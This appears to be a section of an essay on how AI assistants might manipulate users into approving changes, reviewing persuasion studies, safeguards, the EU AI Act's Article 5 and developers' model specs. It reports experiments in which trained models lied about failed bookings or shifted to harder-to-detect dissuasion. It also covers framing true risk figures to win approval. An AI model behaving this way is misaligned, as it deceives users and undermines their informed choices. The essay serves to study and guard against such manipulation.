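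The AI systems seem to have won by presenting more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages of human length and speed, they made about 12 and only equalled debaters who had received extra coaching. An approval request is usually short, so this advantage might not carry over to the shop owner's assistant. Among people the researchers contacted again, mostly about ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading offers little protection with approval requests, because the assistant needs to persuade someone only until they click.

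People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. A user's sense that an explanation was honest may therefore be as unreliable as their sense that they understood it.

### What personalisation adds

Personalisation seems to matter less than many people feared. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 people. They personalised some models by giving them information about the person, such as their initial opinion and reasons, or by using this information in training along with age, gender and politics. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence added 2.3 points to the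 8.3-point effect of a basic prompt. Training for persuasion had larger effects than personalisation too, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Smaller studies have sometimes found larger effects from personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a study of 900 people by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. That comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more donations than generic ones in one of two experiments. In both, appeals personalised to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, which is one reason a manipulator also needs to guess accurately what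 someone is like.

Software can also adapt to a person's state from moment to moment. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. When the chatbot secretly received these measurements, people rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. They moved towards its position in 53% of conversations with the measurements and 26% of those without. However, the chatbot had instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone only in the conversations with measurements, which might explain part of the difference. The sample was also very small.

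The main results of these studies don't compare people by numeracy, and none of the studies varied the probability format to suit the reader. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI systems' advantage was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4), but knowing little about a policy is different from having trouble with numbers. The results therefore don't show how much an assistant would gain by exploiting low numeracy. The gain might exceed 0.43 points, because a format can target a specific difficulty, while age and politics only weakly predict which argument will work. However, framing experiments suggest a modest difference between numeracy groups, and presenting relative differences makes people in general more inclined to act. A designer who worried only about profiling could miss the larger risk of giving everyone the same persuasive format.

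### Safeguards and their limits

One safeguard is to show both sides of a frame, by telling every owner how many shops lose their records and how many keep them. This doesn't work for every pair of formats, because a relative reduction can make a benefit look larger even beside the two absolute risks, so showing everything may favour approval. The assistant also has to put one side first, and a designer who wanted approvals could choose the order accordingly.

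Developers can look for such effects by comparing choices across formats that people understand equally well. Suppose 70% of owners understand the icon array and the same share understand a sentence with the same figures, but 48% approve after seeing the array and 55% after reading the sentence. Understanding can't easily explain the difference, so something else about the format is probably affecting the choice. A developer would need roughly 800 owners per format for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size.

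The comparison doesn't show which format is biased, since 48% could be too low or 55% too high. The developer could compare both figures with the approval rate among owners who had received a full explanation and answered questions about it correctly. If 49% of those owners approved, the array would seem the safer choice. This benchmark is imperfect, because the explanation's wording and order could influence choices. The developer would also have to check people with low numeracy separately, perhaps with volunteers who take a numeracy test.

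If manipulation depends on secrecy, telling users about the adaptation should help, but the evidence that general notices work is weak. Wei, Qu and colleagues told people halfway through their sessions that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupil size. Afterwards, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and the measurements gave it an advantage of only 0.33 points. But the researchers found no clear sign that the notice weakened the link between the measurements and changes of opinion. The notice always came at the same point, so tiredness or practice could also explain the lower ratings. With 24 people, the study could also have missed a real effect on opinions.

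Other research suggests that notices affect people's trust more than their choices. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, researchers have not found that labelling messages as written by AI makes them less persuasive. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes a study in which people often overlooked personalised adverts in a chatbot's replies unless the chatbot disclosed them, and trusted the chatbot less when it did.

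The shop owner can't tell from a notice such as "This message is personalised" what the assistant changed or whether it mattered. Wei, Qu and colleagues recommend letting people inspect the adaptation and offering a mode that really doesn't use their data. For a risk message, the assistant could add a button that shows the version other users see, with the reason for the difference. Designers could also quickly check their own rules by asking whether the company would be happy to print the reason for each one. A company would be happy to print "I added a picture because people understand it better", but not "I left out the starting risk because people like you approve more often without it". Even so, a less numerate reader might not see why two true versions could lead to different choices.

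The last safeguard is to keep approval out of the objective. The assistant would choose only from templates the developer had tested for understanding, and the system choosing among them would receive no data on which ones won approval. This removes the incentive that made the two systems in the example behave differently. But approval can still influence the objective indirectly, through completed tasks, sales, or a thumbs-up from users who like an assistant that gets things done. Understanding can also be a poor target if the test is too easy, because a system could score well by repeating the exact number that the next question asks for.

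Trying to filter out bad behaviour afterwards has worked less well in experiments. Williams and colleagues added safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of it in some runs, with little effect. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which was harder to detect. Wei, Desai and colleagues got their best results by combining guidance on acceptable methods with penalties for unacceptable ones. Teaching models to detect invented claims did not reliably help on its own.

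Penalties also depend on what the developer counts as unacceptable. Anchoring uses a first figure or comparison to shape later judgments. Wei, Desai and colleagues class it as acceptable, but Susser and colleagues list it among the means of manipulation. A penalty based on the first view could leave an assistant free to open with whatever figure made the change look best.

Developers should record approval rates even if they never use them as a reward. If approvals of the same kind of change rise while understanding does not improve, the message may have started to persuade people for the wrong reasons.

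### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. One part covers subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques, and another covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both apply only if the practice causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

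That condition probably excludes the shop owner's case. If "a third lower" led her to spend a modest sum on a change she didn't need, few people would call the harm significant. The same wording might be covered if it persuaded someone to risk their savings or delete the only copy of their business records. Akbulut and colleagues also study milder harms, explaining that small losses can add up across many users.

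The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's ban on manipulative techniques applies even without any intention to manipulate. The law therefore avoids the main difficulty with defining manipulation as intentional hidden influence. A company couldn't defend itself just by saying its software found a misleading phrase by trial and error.

The rule on vulnerabilities covers only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, according to a summary by EPR, a European network of disability services. Low numeracy isn't on the list. It is more common among older and poorer people, and a severe difficulty with numbers might count as a disability, but the rule would not obviously cover an educated shop owner in her forties who misreads percentages. If either rule applied to an assistant that exploited her misreading, the ban on manipulative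 techniques would be the more natural fit.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain in more detail how to apply Article 5. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that they recognise "lawful persuasion", which is transparent and respects individual autonomy. They also list dark patterns, interface designs that trick or push people into a choice, as an example of manipulative or deceptive techniques. A format chosen for clarity and visibly explained seems to count as lawful persuasion. The Act separately requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI system, but meeting that duty would not make a manipulative message legal. The guidelines help interpret the Act but are not binding law, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) said of the draft version.

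### What developers publish about manipulation

According to Akbulut and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta refer to manipulation or related ideas in model cards, which report a model's test results, or in model specs, which describe how a model should behave. A behaviour rule can cover the many approval requests that are too minor for Article 5, but how much it helps the shop owner depends on whether it covers true statements chosen for their effect, such as "a third lower", which a rule against lying would allow.

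Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs and behaviour, and results differed between topics and countries. A low count of these cues would therefore be weak evidence that an assistant was safe to use for approval requests. The developer would also have to measure whether users, including those with low numeracy, understood what they were approving.
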